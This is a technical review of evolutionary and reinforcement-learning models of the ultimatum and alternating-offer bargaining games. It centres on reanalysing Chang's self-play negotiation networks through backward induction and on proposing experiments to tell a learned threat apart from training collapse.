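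### Why refusing pays when others find out

Now suppose that a proposer who normally offers 0.5 has a probability k of learning that the responder accepts low offers, and offers 0.1 in that case. The average offer to such a responder falls by a = 0.4k. Offers to responders who insist on half stay the same, as do the offers of rational and hardline proposers. The payoffs become:

| | Rational | Altruistic | Fair | Hardline |
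|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 1.4 − a | 0.5 − a | 0.1 |
| Altruistic | 0.6 + a | 1 | 1 − a | 0.6 |
| Fair | 0.5 + a | 1 + a | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hardline | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

A fair agent now earns a more than an altruist from every partner who normally offers high, and still earns 0.1 less from every partner who offers low. If X is the share of agents who normally offer high, fair agents do better than altruists when

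a·X > 0.1(1 − X).

When nearly everyone offers high, even a very small a gives fair agents an advantage over altruists, so selection steadily pushes the population back towards fairness instead of letting it drift towards altruism. With k = 1/4 and a = 0.1, fair agents outperform altruists as long as more than half the population offers high.

A responder who refuses an offer of 0.1 still gives up 0.1, but benefits later because other proposers make better offers to someone with no record of accepting less. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, describe this as commitment and point out that reputation is only one way for proposers to recognise a committed responder.

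The share of the population that rational agents must exceed to take over also rises, from 0.5 to 0.5 + a, which is 60% when a = 0.1. But a lone fair agent among rational ones earns only 0.6, while they earn 1, so reputation alone does not turn a low-offer population into a fair one. Sigmund and colleagues argue that random fluctuations will favour fairness in the long run because fair agents need a smaller share to win. That share is still about 40%, however, and a large population could take extremely long to reach it by chance.

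If high proposers always know the responder's type, a = 0.4 and the original result reverses. In a population of only rational and altruistic agents, both types earn the same, so their shares drift. Once altruists exceed a fifth of the population, fair agents can invade and take over.

### Any offer and any threshold

Sigmund and colleagues also simulated 100 agents who could have any offer and threshold between 0 and 1, subject to one restriction. Each agent played about 50 games per generation in each role. Agents reproduced in proportion to their earnings, and offspring inherited both values with random changes of up to 0.005. A proposer offered the smaller of its usual amount and the lowest amount it knew the responder had accepted. One time in ten, it tried an offer up to 0.1 below its usual one.

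When nobody learned about other agents' deals, average offers and thresholds stayed near zero. As the fraction of agents who heard about each accepted deal increased, both averages approached one half, with thresholds slightly below offers. More games per generation had a similar effect because they gave responders more chances to benefit from a reputation.

An agent's offer and threshold could not add up to more than 1. Sigmund and colleagues justified this restriction by assuming that agents would not demand more as responders than they kept as proposers. Without it, they report, perfectly informed proposers end up offering almost the whole pie. Reputation therefore explains why offers rise, but they stop at half because of the restriction.

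Akdeniz and van Veelen removed the restriction and let the highest known threshold that a proposer would match evolve. Average thresholds rose as proposers became more likely to know them. Uninformed proposers also raised their offers, because they faced responders who refused low ones. When every proposer knew the threshold, responders had the advantage that proposers have in the ordinary game. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect real offers to stay at or below half because proposers can commit more easily than responders, but their model does not include this difference.

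### Fair offers between strangers

Fair offers may evolve without reputation if payoffs only weakly influence who reproduces. In *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (2013), Rand, Tarnita and colleagues simulated 100 agents who played everyone else once in each role, with no information about past behaviour. In each step, one random agent died and another reproduced with probability proportional to exp(wπ), where π was its average payoff and w the strength of selection. With probability u, the offspring received a random offer and threshold instead of inheriting its parent's.

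When mutations are rare, a new strategy usually dies out or takes over before the next one appears. Strategies therefore compete in pairs, and success depends on earning more than the rival. If two agents each use a single number as both offer and threshold, 0.4 for the first and 0.3 for the second, the second accepts the first's offer but the first refuses the second's. The first agent, which has the higher threshold, therefore earns 0.6 and the second earns 0.4.

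For an agent whose number is x, the lead over a rival with a lower number is 1 − 2x. Against a rival with a higher number y, only the rival's offer succeeds, so the lead is 2y − 1, which may be negative. Averaging over rivals spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives

x(1 − 2x) + ∫ₓ¹(2y − 1)dy = 2x − 3x².

This is largest at x = 1/3. A strategy with a higher x beats more rivals, but by a smaller margin. Rand and colleagues find that offering 1/3 and demanding at least 1/3 remains the most common strategy when offer and threshold can differ, if selection is very weak and mutations are rare.

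Frequent mutation has a different effect. It spreads thresholds evenly from 0 to 1, much like the random starts in Roth and Erev's simulations, and the best offer is again one half, since an offer of p earns p(1 − p) on average. The best threshold is zero. Between these extremes, with N agents and Nu above 1, the most common strategy under very weak selection is

offer = (1 + Nu)/(4 + 2Nu), threshold = 1/(2 + Nu).

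With 100 agents and a 2% mutation rate, the offer is 0.375 and the threshold is 0.25. Strong selection brings both close to zero.

Rand and colleagues also had 140 people play for $0.40. Participants who said they found it harder to tell who was successful in daily life offered more and demanded more. Those who thought first impressions were unreliable offered more but did not demand more. Both patterns match the model's predictions for weak selection and frequent mutation. However, the survey answers are only rough proxies for selection strength or mutation rate, and the correlations do not show how people acquired their strategies.

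Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that much of the simulated fairness comes from how the models generate mutations. Mutant offers and thresholds average 0.5 whatever the parent's strategy, so when selection lowers the population's average below 0.5, mutation raises it. They find the same bias in the noise that Gale and colleagues used. When they limited mutations to within 0.1 of the parent's value, offers and thresholds fell substantially. Weaker selection could raise them again, but the average is 0.5 with no selection at all, so matching human averages this way is weak evidence for the model.

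Weak selection also predicts the wrong pattern of variation. With rare mutations, nearly everyone in the simulated population has the same strategy at any one time, but that strategy changes greatly over time. Human populations show more variation within groups and less between them. Akdeniz and van Veelen add that models in which refusing brings no benefit predict that low thresholds will be more common than high ones. In pooled experiments, more people had thresholds between 0.25 and 0.5 than below 0.25. This criticism is less decisive against the model by Rand and colleagues, in which the most common strategy often had a threshold above zero. When only two strategies compete in their model, refusing an offer can help a player by reducing the rival's payoff more than the player's own.

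Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, question why selection would be weak for something as important as dividing resources. They instead put agents in small groups and required a minimum interval between births. Extra food then could not speed up reproduction much, which reduced the benefit of low offers. Refusals still wasted resources, and groups with fewer refusals grew faster. Average offers ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across the main settings, close to the human average of 0.415. The same birth intervals had little effect when agents could meet anyone in the population. Persistent food shortages also lowered offers.

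### Meeting the same partner again

In a repeated game, a responder can benefit from refusing a low offer if the same proposer later offers more. Mandal and colleagues studied this with separate populations of proposers, who made a high or low offer, and responders, who made a high or low demand. Each agent's strategy was to always choose high, always choose low, copy the other side's previous choice or do the opposite. All agents started high except those that always chose low.

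Suppose a proposer who always offers 0.1 meets a responder who copies. The responder refuses the first offer but then copies the low choice and accepts every later one. If c is the probability of another round, the proposer earns 0.9c on average per expected round. A proposer who copies would earn 0.5 with the same responder, so always offering low is better when

0.9c > 0.5, or c > 5/9.

This rate is the same as the break-even rate in the one-round game and corresponds to an expected length of only 2.25 rounds. In longer games, a population in which both sides copy can no longer resist agents who always choose low. Copying a low offer here means accepting it, so it doesn't punish the proposer the way copying a selfish partner does in the prisoner's dilemma.

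Responders who always demand half do not have this problem. When paired with proposers who copy, they can resist agents who always choose low, no matter how long the game lasts. But the low-offer population is also stable, so repetition does not guarantee that fair offers will replace low ones.

Mandal and colleagues ran simulations with mutation and a low offer of 0.05, starting from populations that always chose low. With 50 agents in each role and strong selection, fair outcomes were more common when c was 0.3 than when it was 0.9. In the longer games, pairs in which both sides copied nearly disappeared, and most remaining fairness came from responders who always demanded half. Larger populations were also less fair under stronger selection. These results may not extend to ordinary repeated bargaining, because both sides chose simultaneously and the responder could react only to the previous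 offer.

### Evolution and learning from experience

The replicator equation can also describe an individual learner. In Roth and Erev's basic rule, a player adds each payoff to the propensity of the action that earned it. Let T be the sum of the player's propensities, p_k the probability of action k, u_k its expected payoff and ū the player's average payoff. When T is large, the expected change in one round is approximately

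Δp_k = p_k(u_k − ū)/T.

This is the replicator equation with probabilities in place of population shares, except for the factor 1/T, which slows learning as experience accumulates. A responder who learns this way can therefore stop refusing low offers, much as a fair population does.

The similarity is weaker when agents inherit or copy whole strategies. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes imitating successful others from learning through one's own rewards. Imitation requires information about other agents' earnings, which people often lack. In the four-type model, imitators also copy an offer and a threshold together, so a threshold that earns less for responders can spread because the offer paired with it succeeds for proposers. When a reinforcement learner adjusts the two separately, success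 as a proposer does not reinforce its threshold.

The difference between selection and learning matters most for refusals. In Rand and colleagues' model, refusing can help a strategy spread by reducing a rival's earnings, but a learner that tracks only its own reward gains nothing from this. The reputation mechanism applies more easily to learners, because a reputation for refusing brings the responder better offers. Chang compares refusals by neural networks in self-play with this mechanism. Selection acts on an agent's total earnings, which include the gains from those better offers, but a learner that scores each game separately cannot link those gains to the earlier refusal.

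## Two neural networks trained against each other with a low and a fair offer

Chang used the evolutionary model's two offers, 0.1 and 0.5, in a game of up to 20 rounds, and replaced the four fixed types with neural networks trained in self-play. After each rejection, the pie shrank by 10% in one version of the game and grew by 30% in the other. Chang concluded that the agents used the threat of delay to get better offers, cooperated by letting the pie grow, and moved from low offers to fair ones as a game went on. Backward induction explains much of this behavior without assuming empty threats or cooperation. With a shrinking pie, a selfish player may do best to reject the opening offer. With a growing pie, two selfish players wait until the last round, though the fair offers made in that round are harder to explain.

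The experiment with the 20-round game comes from a dissertation of February 2020, and the results below are taken from that text. Chang's *Multi-issue negotiation with deep reinforcement learning* (2021) is the journal version. Chang called the use of deep reinforcement learning in bargaining unexplored, which was nearly true. Bagga, Paoletti and colleagues (2020) had presented an agent with the same general design a month earlier, in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Concurrent Bilateral Negotiation*, and *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Bargaining under Risk* is another early case. Bagga and colleagues first trained their agent on synthetic market data, whereas the agents in the 20-round game learned only by playing.

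### How the agent works

The agent uses one network to decide whether to accept and another to choose its offers. Both take two numbers as input: the offer on the table and the current round. The acceptance network converts these into 512 intermediate values. From them one part of the network, the actor, computes a score for accepting, h_A, and a score for rejecting, h_R. The scores determine the probability of accepting:

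P(accept) = e^(h_A) / (e^(h_A) + e^(h_R)).

The agent has a 50% chance of accepting when the scores for accepting and rejecting are equal, and about a 90% chance when the score for accepting is 2.2 higher. If the agent rejects, the offer network picks a counter-offer of either 0.1 or 0.5.

The networks receive no record of earlier rounds or games, so an agent can't punish a partner for previous low offers or base its own offers on what a responder has accepted before. In the evolving populations, information about past acceptances sustained fair offers. Within a game, an agent's behaviour can change only with the latest offer and the round number.

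A second part of each network, the critic, predicts the reward. After a game, training compares the reward R with the prediction q:

A = R − q.

Training adjusts the critic to reduce A². The actor makes a choice more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose the critic predicts a payoff of 0.3 for a responder facing an offer of 0.1. The responder rejects the offer, makes a counter-offer and ends up with 0.45. A is then 0.45 − 0.3 = 0.15, so the rejection becomes more likely. The objective in Chang's paper adds up rewards without a learning discount γ, so only δ discounts later payoffs.

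Each player's reward is its share of the pie, or −1 if the players do not agree within 20 rounds. Self-play training ran for up to 3,000 epochs and stopped early if game length had been stable for 500 epochs. In Chang's pseudo-code, each epoch consists of one game, followed by an update to one acceptance network and one offer network based on both players' choices. This suggests that both players used the same two networks. The networks can still treat the players differently, because the round number indicates whose turn it is.

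### What the agents learned to do

P1 is the player who makes the opening offer, and P2 is the other player. With the shrinking pie (δ = 0.9), P2's reward was low at first and then rose, while P1's fell and game length approached one round. Chang infers that P2 learned to reject P1's offer and that P1 learned to accept. In Chang's account, perfectly rational agents would have settled immediately, but P2 prolonged the game to force a better deal. Chang compares this with a non-credible threat that seemed to emerge when the networks bargained over three issues.

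With the growing pie (δ = 1.3), games lengthened during training to close to 20 rounds. By round 20, the pie has grown to 1.3¹⁹, or about 146, times its original size. P1's mixture of 47% low and 53% fair offers comes from the final round of this game. Chang gives no such figures for the shrinking pie.

Chang attributes the dips in P1's reward to short spells of fair offers in one place and to missed deadlines in another. Both would lower the curve, since switching from a successful low offer to a fair one reduces the proposer's reward by about 58 in the last round, and missing the deadline reduces it by more than twice as much.

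Chang also plotted the probability of each choice over one game. In both versions, the agents began with low offers, and fair offers became more likely as the rounds passed, which Chang describes as a shift from the rational type to the fair type. Agreement was most likely near the beginning in the version where the pie shrank and near the deadline in the version where it grew.

### Why rejecting can pay when the pie shrinks

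Chang did not solve the game for players limited to two offers. The calculations below are new and use the same backward induction as for the ordinary game.

In the last round, the responder gets 0.1 by accepting a low offer and −1 by rejecting it. It accepts, so the proposer offers 0.1. One round earlier, the responder can reject and become the last proposer, which would give it 0.9 of a pie that has shrunk to 0.9, or 0.81. Both available offers are worth less than that, so it rejects either one. With three rounds left, if the responder rejects, its own counter-offer will be rejected too, and it will receive 0.1 of a pie that has shrunk twice. That is worth 0.081, so it accepts 0.1.

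The table continues the calculation for both versions of the game. It gives the value of rejecting as a fraction of the pie in that round, except in the last round, where rejecting brings the fixed penalty.

| Rounds left | Value of rejecting, δ = 0.9 | Responder's choice | Value of rejecting, δ = 1.3 | Responder's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Accepts 0.1 | −1 | Accepts 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | Rejects both offers | 1.17 | Rejects both offers |
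| 3 | 0.081 | Accepts 0.1 | 0.169 | Accepts only 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.81 | Rejects both offers | 1.977 | Rejects both offers |
| 5 | 0.081 | Accepts 0.1 | 0.286 | Accepts only 0.5 |

For δ = 0.9, the outcome depends on whether the game has an odd or even number of rounds. If the number is odd, P1 offers 0.1 and P2 accepts at once. If it is even, P2 rejects whatever P1 offers and then offers 0.1 in round two, which P1 accepts, leaving P1 with 0.09 and P2 with 0.81 after discounting.

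This equilibrium includes a delay that wastes a tenth of the pie. The opening proposer can't prevent the delay because the responder can get more by waiting than the highest available offer, 0.5. When only 0.1 and 0.5 can be offered, selfish players agree on a nine-to-one split one round later than they do with 20 rounds and any offer allowed, where they agree immediately on an offer of 0.538.

Chang's result for the shrinking pie resembles the case with an even number of rounds. P2 gained, P1 lost, and the games seem to have ended after about one rejection. If P2 was playing the equilibrium for that case, its threat to refuse was credible, because refusing gets it 0.81, compared with 0.1 from accepting a low offer and 0.5 from accepting a fair one.

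The final rewards could help confirm this. Rewards near 0.81 for P2 and 0.09 for P1 would fit the equilibrium. If P2 instead rejected the opening offer and then proposed an even split, each player would get 0.45. P2's reward would rise in both cases, so we can't tell the two outcomes apart from the direction of the reward curves alone.

It is also unclear who would have made the last offer. A deadline of 20 and a final pie of 1.3¹⁹ both suggest 20 rounds, which would make P2 the last proposer. But Chang attributes the offers in the final round of the growing-pie game to P1, which would require an odd number of rounds. In the pseudo-code, the players swap places after a rejection, so "P1" may mean the current proposer.

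With an odd number of rounds, P2 should accept the opening offer of 0.1, but rejecting it lowers P2's payoff by only 0.019. Rejecting can even raise its payoff against a partner that is still learning. If P1 accepts half of all offers, P2 can reject 0.1, offer 0.1 in the next round and expect 0.405 from that round alone. P2's refusals are therefore compatible with selfish learning, whichever player proposes last.

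Agents that settle in round two also have almost no experience of round 20, where backward induction begins. If players accept half of all offers, only about six of 3,000 games reach round 10. The match with the 20-round equilibrium may therefore be partly luck. Training with deadlines of two and three rounds would be a better test, because agents would often reach the final round. The equilibrium gives P2 0.81 of the pie in the two-round game and P1 0.9 in the three-round game.

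The lack of experience also weakens the evidence for a shift to fair offers late in the shrinking-pie game. An untrained offer network that scores both offers equally makes fair offers half the time. If training taught the agents to make low offers in the first few rounds but barely changed their behaviour in later rounds, the probability of a fair offer could rise towards 50% during a game without the agents learning anything about fairness.

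The four types are a poor guide to this game in any case. In equilibrium, the player who proposes last offers low and refuses even an offer of half, which is stricter than the hardline type. The other player accepts low offers, but its own offers always fail, so it has no reason to prefer making a low offer or a fair one. It could therefore look rational or altruistic, although both players care only about their own payoffs.

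A different discount can make selfish players split evenly. At δ = 0.5, a responder with two rounds left can get 0.45 by waiting, so it refuses 0.1 and accepts 0.5, and the proposer does best to offer half. With three or more rounds left, waiting is worth 0.25, and both players make the same choices. Every game of two or more rounds therefore ends at once in an even split. The nine-to-one outcomes seen at δ = 0.9 occur only when δ is between 5/9 and 1, because below 5/9 the chance to propose last is worth less than half the current pie.

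### Why selfish players wait when the pie grows

When the pie grows by 30% per round, the player who will propose last can always gain by waiting. With two rounds left, rejecting an offer is worth 1.17 times the whole current pie to this player, so no offer is large enough to accept.

The other player is less patient and would accept half with three rounds left, because waiting brings it only 0.169 of the current pie. But the last proposer has no reason to offer half. If it makes a low offer that is rejected, it can expect 0.9 of a pie that will grow by 30% twice, which is worth 1.521 times the current pie. The low offers that Chang observed early in these games fit this equilibrium, in which the purpose of a low offer is to keep the game going.

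In the 20-round game, both players therefore wait until the end and then agree on an offer of 0.1. The proposer gets about 131.6 and the responder about 14.6, which is more than 14 times the entire original pie. The players would also wait if the pie grew by only 1% per round, because any growth makes the last responder prefer a low offer at the end to the same offer two rounds earlier.

Chang treats waiting as cooperation because the growing-pie game resembles the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. In the centipede game, two players alternate turns, and each turn a player either takes most of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passes. In Chang's example, the pot starts at 1 and grows by 1 each turn. A player who ends the game gets 90% of the pot. If both players pass every time, the pot reaches 7 and they split it evenly.

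| Turn | Player to move | Payoff from taking | Payoff from passing if the other then takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | P2 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | P1 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | P2 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | P1 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 6 | P2 | 5.4 | 3.5 (even split, no further turn) |

P2 would take on turn 6, so P1 should take on turn 5, and so on back to the start. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, P1 takes 0.9 immediately, although both players would get 3.5 by passing to the end. A player who passes gives up a certain gain and relies on the other to pass as well. People in experiments often pass for several turns, which can reasonably be called cooperation.

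In the growing-pie game, a proposer who wants 0.9 of the current pie needs the responder to accept 0.1, and the responder does better by refusing. If the proposer could take 0.9 without the responder's consent, it would do so with two rounds left, because waiting would bring it only 0.13. The same comparison would apply in every earlier round, so the game would end immediately.

Waiting is therefore weak evidence that the agents cooperate and better evidence that they can plan, since they learned to pass up small early deals for a much larger one many rounds later.

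### The fair offers in the last round

In equilibrium, the proposer always offers 0.1 in the last round. Chang's proposer offered half 53% of the time. This can be profitable if the responder refuses enough low offers. The final pie is worth 146.2, so a low offer brings the proposer 131.6 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. A fair offer brings 73.1, assuming the responder always accepts it. The low offer earns more when

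131.6·p − (1 − p) > 73.1, or p > 0.559,

where p is the rate at which the responder accepts low offers. Next to a pie of 146, the penalty of −1 hardly matters, so the rate is almost exactly the 5/9 of the ultimatum game. If the responder sometimes refuses fair offers too, what matters is the ratio. Low offers then pay if the responder accepts them more than about 56% as often as fair ones.

A proposer who deliberately mixes the two offers should be indifferent between them, which would mean that the responder refuses about 44% of low offers. With 47% low offers, the proposer would average 73 and the responder 42, compared with the responder's 14.6 in equilibrium. The responder would benefit overall from refusing, even though it gives up 15.6 each time.

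The training method gives the responder no credit for this benefit. At the break-even rate, an accurate critic would predict a reward of about 7.7 for a responder facing a low offer in the last round. Accepting brings 14.6, so A is 6.9 and accepting becomes more likely. Rejecting brings −1, so A is −8.7 and rejecting becomes less likely. Both updates favour accepting, so a refusal rate of 44% can't be a stable result of this learning rule, and the rejections need another explanation.

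The refusals of low offers in round 20 may be left over from earlier rounds. The responder does well to refuse low offers until round 20, when it has to switch at once to accepting them. A network that takes the round number as an ordinary input may spread this change over several rounds. Chang saw a similar problem when networks played against scripted opponents that made steadily better offers. The networks tended to accept a little before the best moment, because waiting too long brought the deadline penalty. If the switch in self-play is also gradual, some low offers in round 20 will still fail, and the proposer will learn to offer half more often. The refusals would then act as a threat, although training did not select them for that purpose.

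Mistaken refusals of fair offers should disappear sooner than mistaken refusals of low ones. A responder that refuses half in the last round loses 74, nearly five times what it loses by refusing a low offer, so training corrects that mistake more strongly. The responder can therefore learn to accept fair offers reliably while it still refuses many low ones. Roth and Erev's slow-learning responders were in a similar position.

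The mixture may also reflect very little learning. An untrained offer network with equal scores would split its offers 50–50, and 47–53 is close to that. The agents played at most 3,000 games, and they got regular practice in the last round only after they had learned to wait that long. A third possibility, given the dips in P1's reward, is that the proposer alternates between low and fair phases.

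The responder's acceptance rate for low offers in round 20 would narrow this down. A rate near 56% would be consistent with a proposer that is indifferent between the two offers. If the rate was much higher, the proposer was still earning less from fair offers than it would have from low ones, and had not finished learning. Longer training would also help. The responder should accept more low offers over time, and the proposer should then return to making them, unless it has already stopped making them and the responder can no longer practice on them.

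### One training run and many

Chang shows one training curve for each version of the game and the choice probabilities from a single game. All the agents have the same network design, and Chang acknowledges that the effects of the number of layers, the learning rate and reward discounting remain to be tested. Simple learners in this game can end up at low or fair offers depending on how they start, so a second run could well have produced a different result.

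More recent work makes such comparisons easier. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a ten-round alternating-offer game to test algorithms that search for equilibria. The players divide several items and neither knows how much the other values them, so a short calculation like the one for two offers would not be enough to find an equilibrium.

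*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares learned bargaining strategies with a known equilibrium, using ten runs per setting. A seller faces a buyer who may or may not value the good highly, and can open with a high price or with a lower one that every buyer accepts. The learning algorithm adjusts each choice according to how much better the alternatives would have done. In settings where the lower price is clearly better in theory, the seller almost never opened high. Near the point of indifference, where the lower price is still better, it opened high 20% of the time on average, with a standard error of 13 percentage points. An error of that size would result if the seller always opened high in two runs and never in the other eight, and it would be much smaller if the seller opened high about a fifth of the time in every run.

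## The same networks bargaining over three issues

Chang also trained the networks to bargain over three issues at once, a game in which both sides can do better than an even split. During self-play, both sides' rewards fell to −1, the penalty for missing the deadline, and offers then became more generous. Chang took this as evidence that one network had learned a non-credible threat. But selfish players have good reason to refuse low offers in this game, and rewards also fell to −1 against an opponent that no threat could influence.

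### A fair deal that beats an even split

Each issue is a separate pie of size 1. An offer now specifies a share of each pie, and the responder must accept or reject the whole package. The two sides value the issues differently.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Side B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

If A and B halve every issue, each side gets 3. If A takes all of issue 3, B takes all of issue 1 and they halve issue 2, each side gets 4. This trade is the Nash bargaining solution, since the product of the two payoffs is 16, compared with 9 for the even split. The even split is therefore equal but wastes a quarter of what each side could have had.

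Trading raises the combined payoff from 6 to 8, the most the two sides can reach. They can split these 8 points anywhere from 3 for A and 5 for B to 5 for A and 3 for B, with one side losing a point for each point the other gains. A can move from 5 to 6 only by taking issue 1, which reduces B's payoff by 3 points.

The networks had to find such trades by trial and error, because neither side's input included the other's values. The offer network also had far more possible offers to choose from than in the two-offer game. It set the centre and spread of three probability distributions and drew a share of each issue from them.

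### The fall to −1

With δ = 0.95, the offering side earned more at first because, according to Chang, the acceptance network would take any package that gave it something. Around epoch 1600, both rewards dropped to −1, and the offering side then conceded more. Chang attributes this to the acceptance network having learned to force the conflict deal and continuing to do so with some probability, which made fairer packages worthwhile. Chang calls this behavior a non-credible threat.

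The argument has four premises:

1. The acceptance network caused the missed deadlines.
2. It would have earned more by accepting, so a purely selfish player would not have refused.
3. Its refusals caused the offer network to concede.
4. It continued to refuse often enough to keep the offers up.

The order of events is consistent with the first and third premises but does not establish either. Whether the second holds depends on what the refusing side could expect from a counter-offer, and whether the fourth holds depends on how often the acceptance network refused after epoch 1600.

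A threat of this kind could work in principle. Suppose the proposer can keep 5 and offer 3, or propose the Nash solution and keep 4. If the greedier package leads to the conflict deal with probability q, the Nash solution is better when

5(1 − q) − q < 4, or q > 1/6.

The responder therefore has to carry out the threat in only one game in six. But a conflict deal requires a refusal in every round, so occasional refusals almost never produce one. If responders refuse each offer with probability r, a 20-round game ends in the conflict deal with probability r²⁰. That is about 1% of games at r = 0.8, and reaching one game in six takes a refusal rate of about 91%. A responder who uses a mixed strategy to threaten the conflict deal has to refuse nearly every offer throughout the game, or refuse every offer until the last round and randomize only there.

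### When refusing is worth more than accepting

*Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2011) solves this type of game for selfish players who know each other's values. As with a single pie, the proposer offers exactly what the responder could get by waiting, but it can now choose which issues to concede, starting with the one where it loses least for each point the responder gains. A proposer with A's values gives up issue 1 first, then issue 2.

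If the responder can get v by waiting, the proposer keeps 6 − v/3 when v is below 3, 8 − v when it is between 3 and 5, and 18 − 3v when it is above 5. Working backwards with Chang's values and δ = 0.95 gives the following results, measured in the value of the pies in that round.

| Rounds left | Responder's acceptance threshold | Proposer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 5.70 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 5.72 |
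| 4 | 5.43 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 4.79 | 3.21 |
| 19 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| 20 | 4.43 | 3.57 |

At the start of a 20-round game, a selfish responder should refuse both the even split, which gives it 3, and the Nash solution, which gives it 4. With 19 rounds it should still refuse the even split. Refusing a low opening package is therefore credible, and an offer network that faces such refusals has to concede. This undermines the second premise for every round except the last, where refusing a package of any value gives the responder −1.

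The calculation assumes that whichever side refuses an offer can make the next one, as in Chang's description of the game. However, Chang labels the two reward curves "Offer Net" and "Accept Net" instead of naming the players. If one side made all the offers, refusing would never lead to a counter-offer, so the equilibrium threshold would be zero in every round and Chang would be right to call the refusals non-credible.

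Credible refusals also do not fully explain the fall to −1, because players in equilibrium agree in the first round. Learners, however, can overdo the sensible strategy of waiting. If both sides learn that waiting brings better offers and neither has yet learned to make them, they can keep refusing each other until the deadline passes.

### Collapse without a threat

Chang saw a similar fall when training the agent to accept or reject offers from an opponent that conceded at a steady rate. Without discounting, waiting brought better offers, so the agent learned to wait longer until it overshot the deadline and its reward dropped sharply. The opponent followed a fixed schedule, so the agent's refusals could not have been a threat. Chang compares the situation to the cliff-walking problem in reinforcement learning, where the best path runs along the edge of a cliff and falling off brings a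 large penalty.

*Cliff Diving* (2022) reports that such drops are common in deep reinforcement learning and that agents can take a long time to recover from them. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) studied an agent that bid in repeated auctions against a rival that always bid 5. At one learning rate, all three of their actor-critic runs improved, then dropped to almost zero reward and stayed there. Near one of these collapses, a bid just above 5 was worth about 15 and a lower bid about 10. The critic's estimates implied values of about −5 for the higher bid and 0 for the lower one, so training pushed the agent towards losing bids.

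An offer network faces the same kind of edge at the acceptance threshold, where a slightly smaller package can turn a deal into a refusal. If the critic's estimates were wrong near that edge, the offers could have fallen below the threshold while the acceptance network stayed the same, and the first premise would be false. The acceptance network may instead have drifted towards refusing. If both players used the same acceptance network, as Chang's pseudo-code suggests, that drift would have affected both at once and made a missed deadline much more likely.

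Chang's pair recovered but the auction runs did not, possibly because the rewards differed. An agent that loses every auction earns zero and learns little from it, while a penalty of −1 pushes a bargaining agent away from whatever it has just done. That penalty could explain both the recovery and the more generous offers, even if the first failures were accidental.

### Telling the explanations apart

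A refusal that lowers an agent's reward in one game might also benefit it by raising offers in later games. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Decoding fairness* that fair offers emerged in repeated ultimatum games when Q-learners valued both past experience and future rewards. This could explain how a non-credible threat survives. But Chang's training rule gives a refusal no credit for better offers in later games.

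Researchers who study pricing algorithms also have to distinguish threats from behavior that only resembles them. When one trained seller cuts its price, its rival often cuts too, and both prices then recover, which looks like punishment. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed that price rises also set off price wars. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, turned off learning in 1,024 trained pairs and forced one seller to change its price. The rival's price fell after a cut in 1,013 pairs and after a rise in 960. The best possible strategy against each fixed rival earned 17.5% more on average than the trained one, so some deviations were profitable despite the apparent punishment.

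Some learned punishments may be real. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that agents punished forced price cuts in every run that reached equilibrium play, with much less variation than among Q-learners. A training curve alone can't show whether the agents learned real punishment.

To test the explanations for Chang's game, a researcher could save the networks before, during and after the fall, turn off learning, and give the acceptance network packages of every value in every round. The explanations predict different responses to these packages.

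| Explanation | Small package in the last round | Generous package in an early round |
|---|---|---|
| Non-credible threat | Often refuses | Accepts |
| Credible refusal | Accepts | Accepts if it is worth more than waiting |
| Drift in the acceptance network | Often refuses | Often refuses |

If the saved acceptance networks all behave alike, the fall must have come from the offer network.

A second experiment would test whether the refusals caused the concessions. The researcher would train some new offer networks against a frozen copy of the acceptance network from before the fall, and others against a frozen copy from after it. The threat works if only the second group learns to offer more. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) used a similar method with pricing algorithms, retraining one while its rival's strategy stayed fixed. The retrained algorithm learned to exploit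 the rival if the two had been colluding.

Finally, the acceptance network could keep learning while the offer network is frozen. Refusals whose only benefit is higher offers in later games should then disappear, because those offers can no longer change, while refusals that lead to a better deal in the same game should remain. All three experiments would need several training runs, since Chang's account is based on a single episode.

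### Fear of the conflict deal

The conflict deal can also shift the split when neither side makes threats. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Bargaining under Risk and Asymmetric Information* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2020), two agents divided a grid by walking over it and claiming cells. If one stepped on a cell the other had claimed, the game ended and both received −1, the same penalty as in Chang's game.

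These agents learned the probability of each possible reward as well as the average reward, so the researchers could make an agent risk-averse by having it judge each action by the average of its worst outcomes. After 120,000 games, an agent got a smaller share the more risk-averse it was and a larger share the more risk-averse its opponent was, as bargaining theory predicts.

In Chang's game, this kind of caution makes a threat far more effective. A proposer that considers average rewards should give up the 5–3 package when it fails more than one time in six, while one that considers only the worst tenth of outcomes should give it up when it fails more than one time in sixty. An uneven split between two learners may therefore reflect a difference in how they treat risk, even if the rules are the same for both.

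In a second game, a seller and a buyer set prices for an item of low or high quality. Both could gain from a sale at either quality, but only the seller knew the quality. Schmid and colleagues found that sales were least likely when the two qualities were about equally common, and that the problem was worse when the buyer placed little extra value on high quality. An uninformed buyer tends to bid what a low-quality item is worth, and the seller won't sell a high-quality item at that price. Missing information can thus cause deals to fail, and Chang's networks also lacked information because they did not know each other's values.

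### Opponents that concede by the clock

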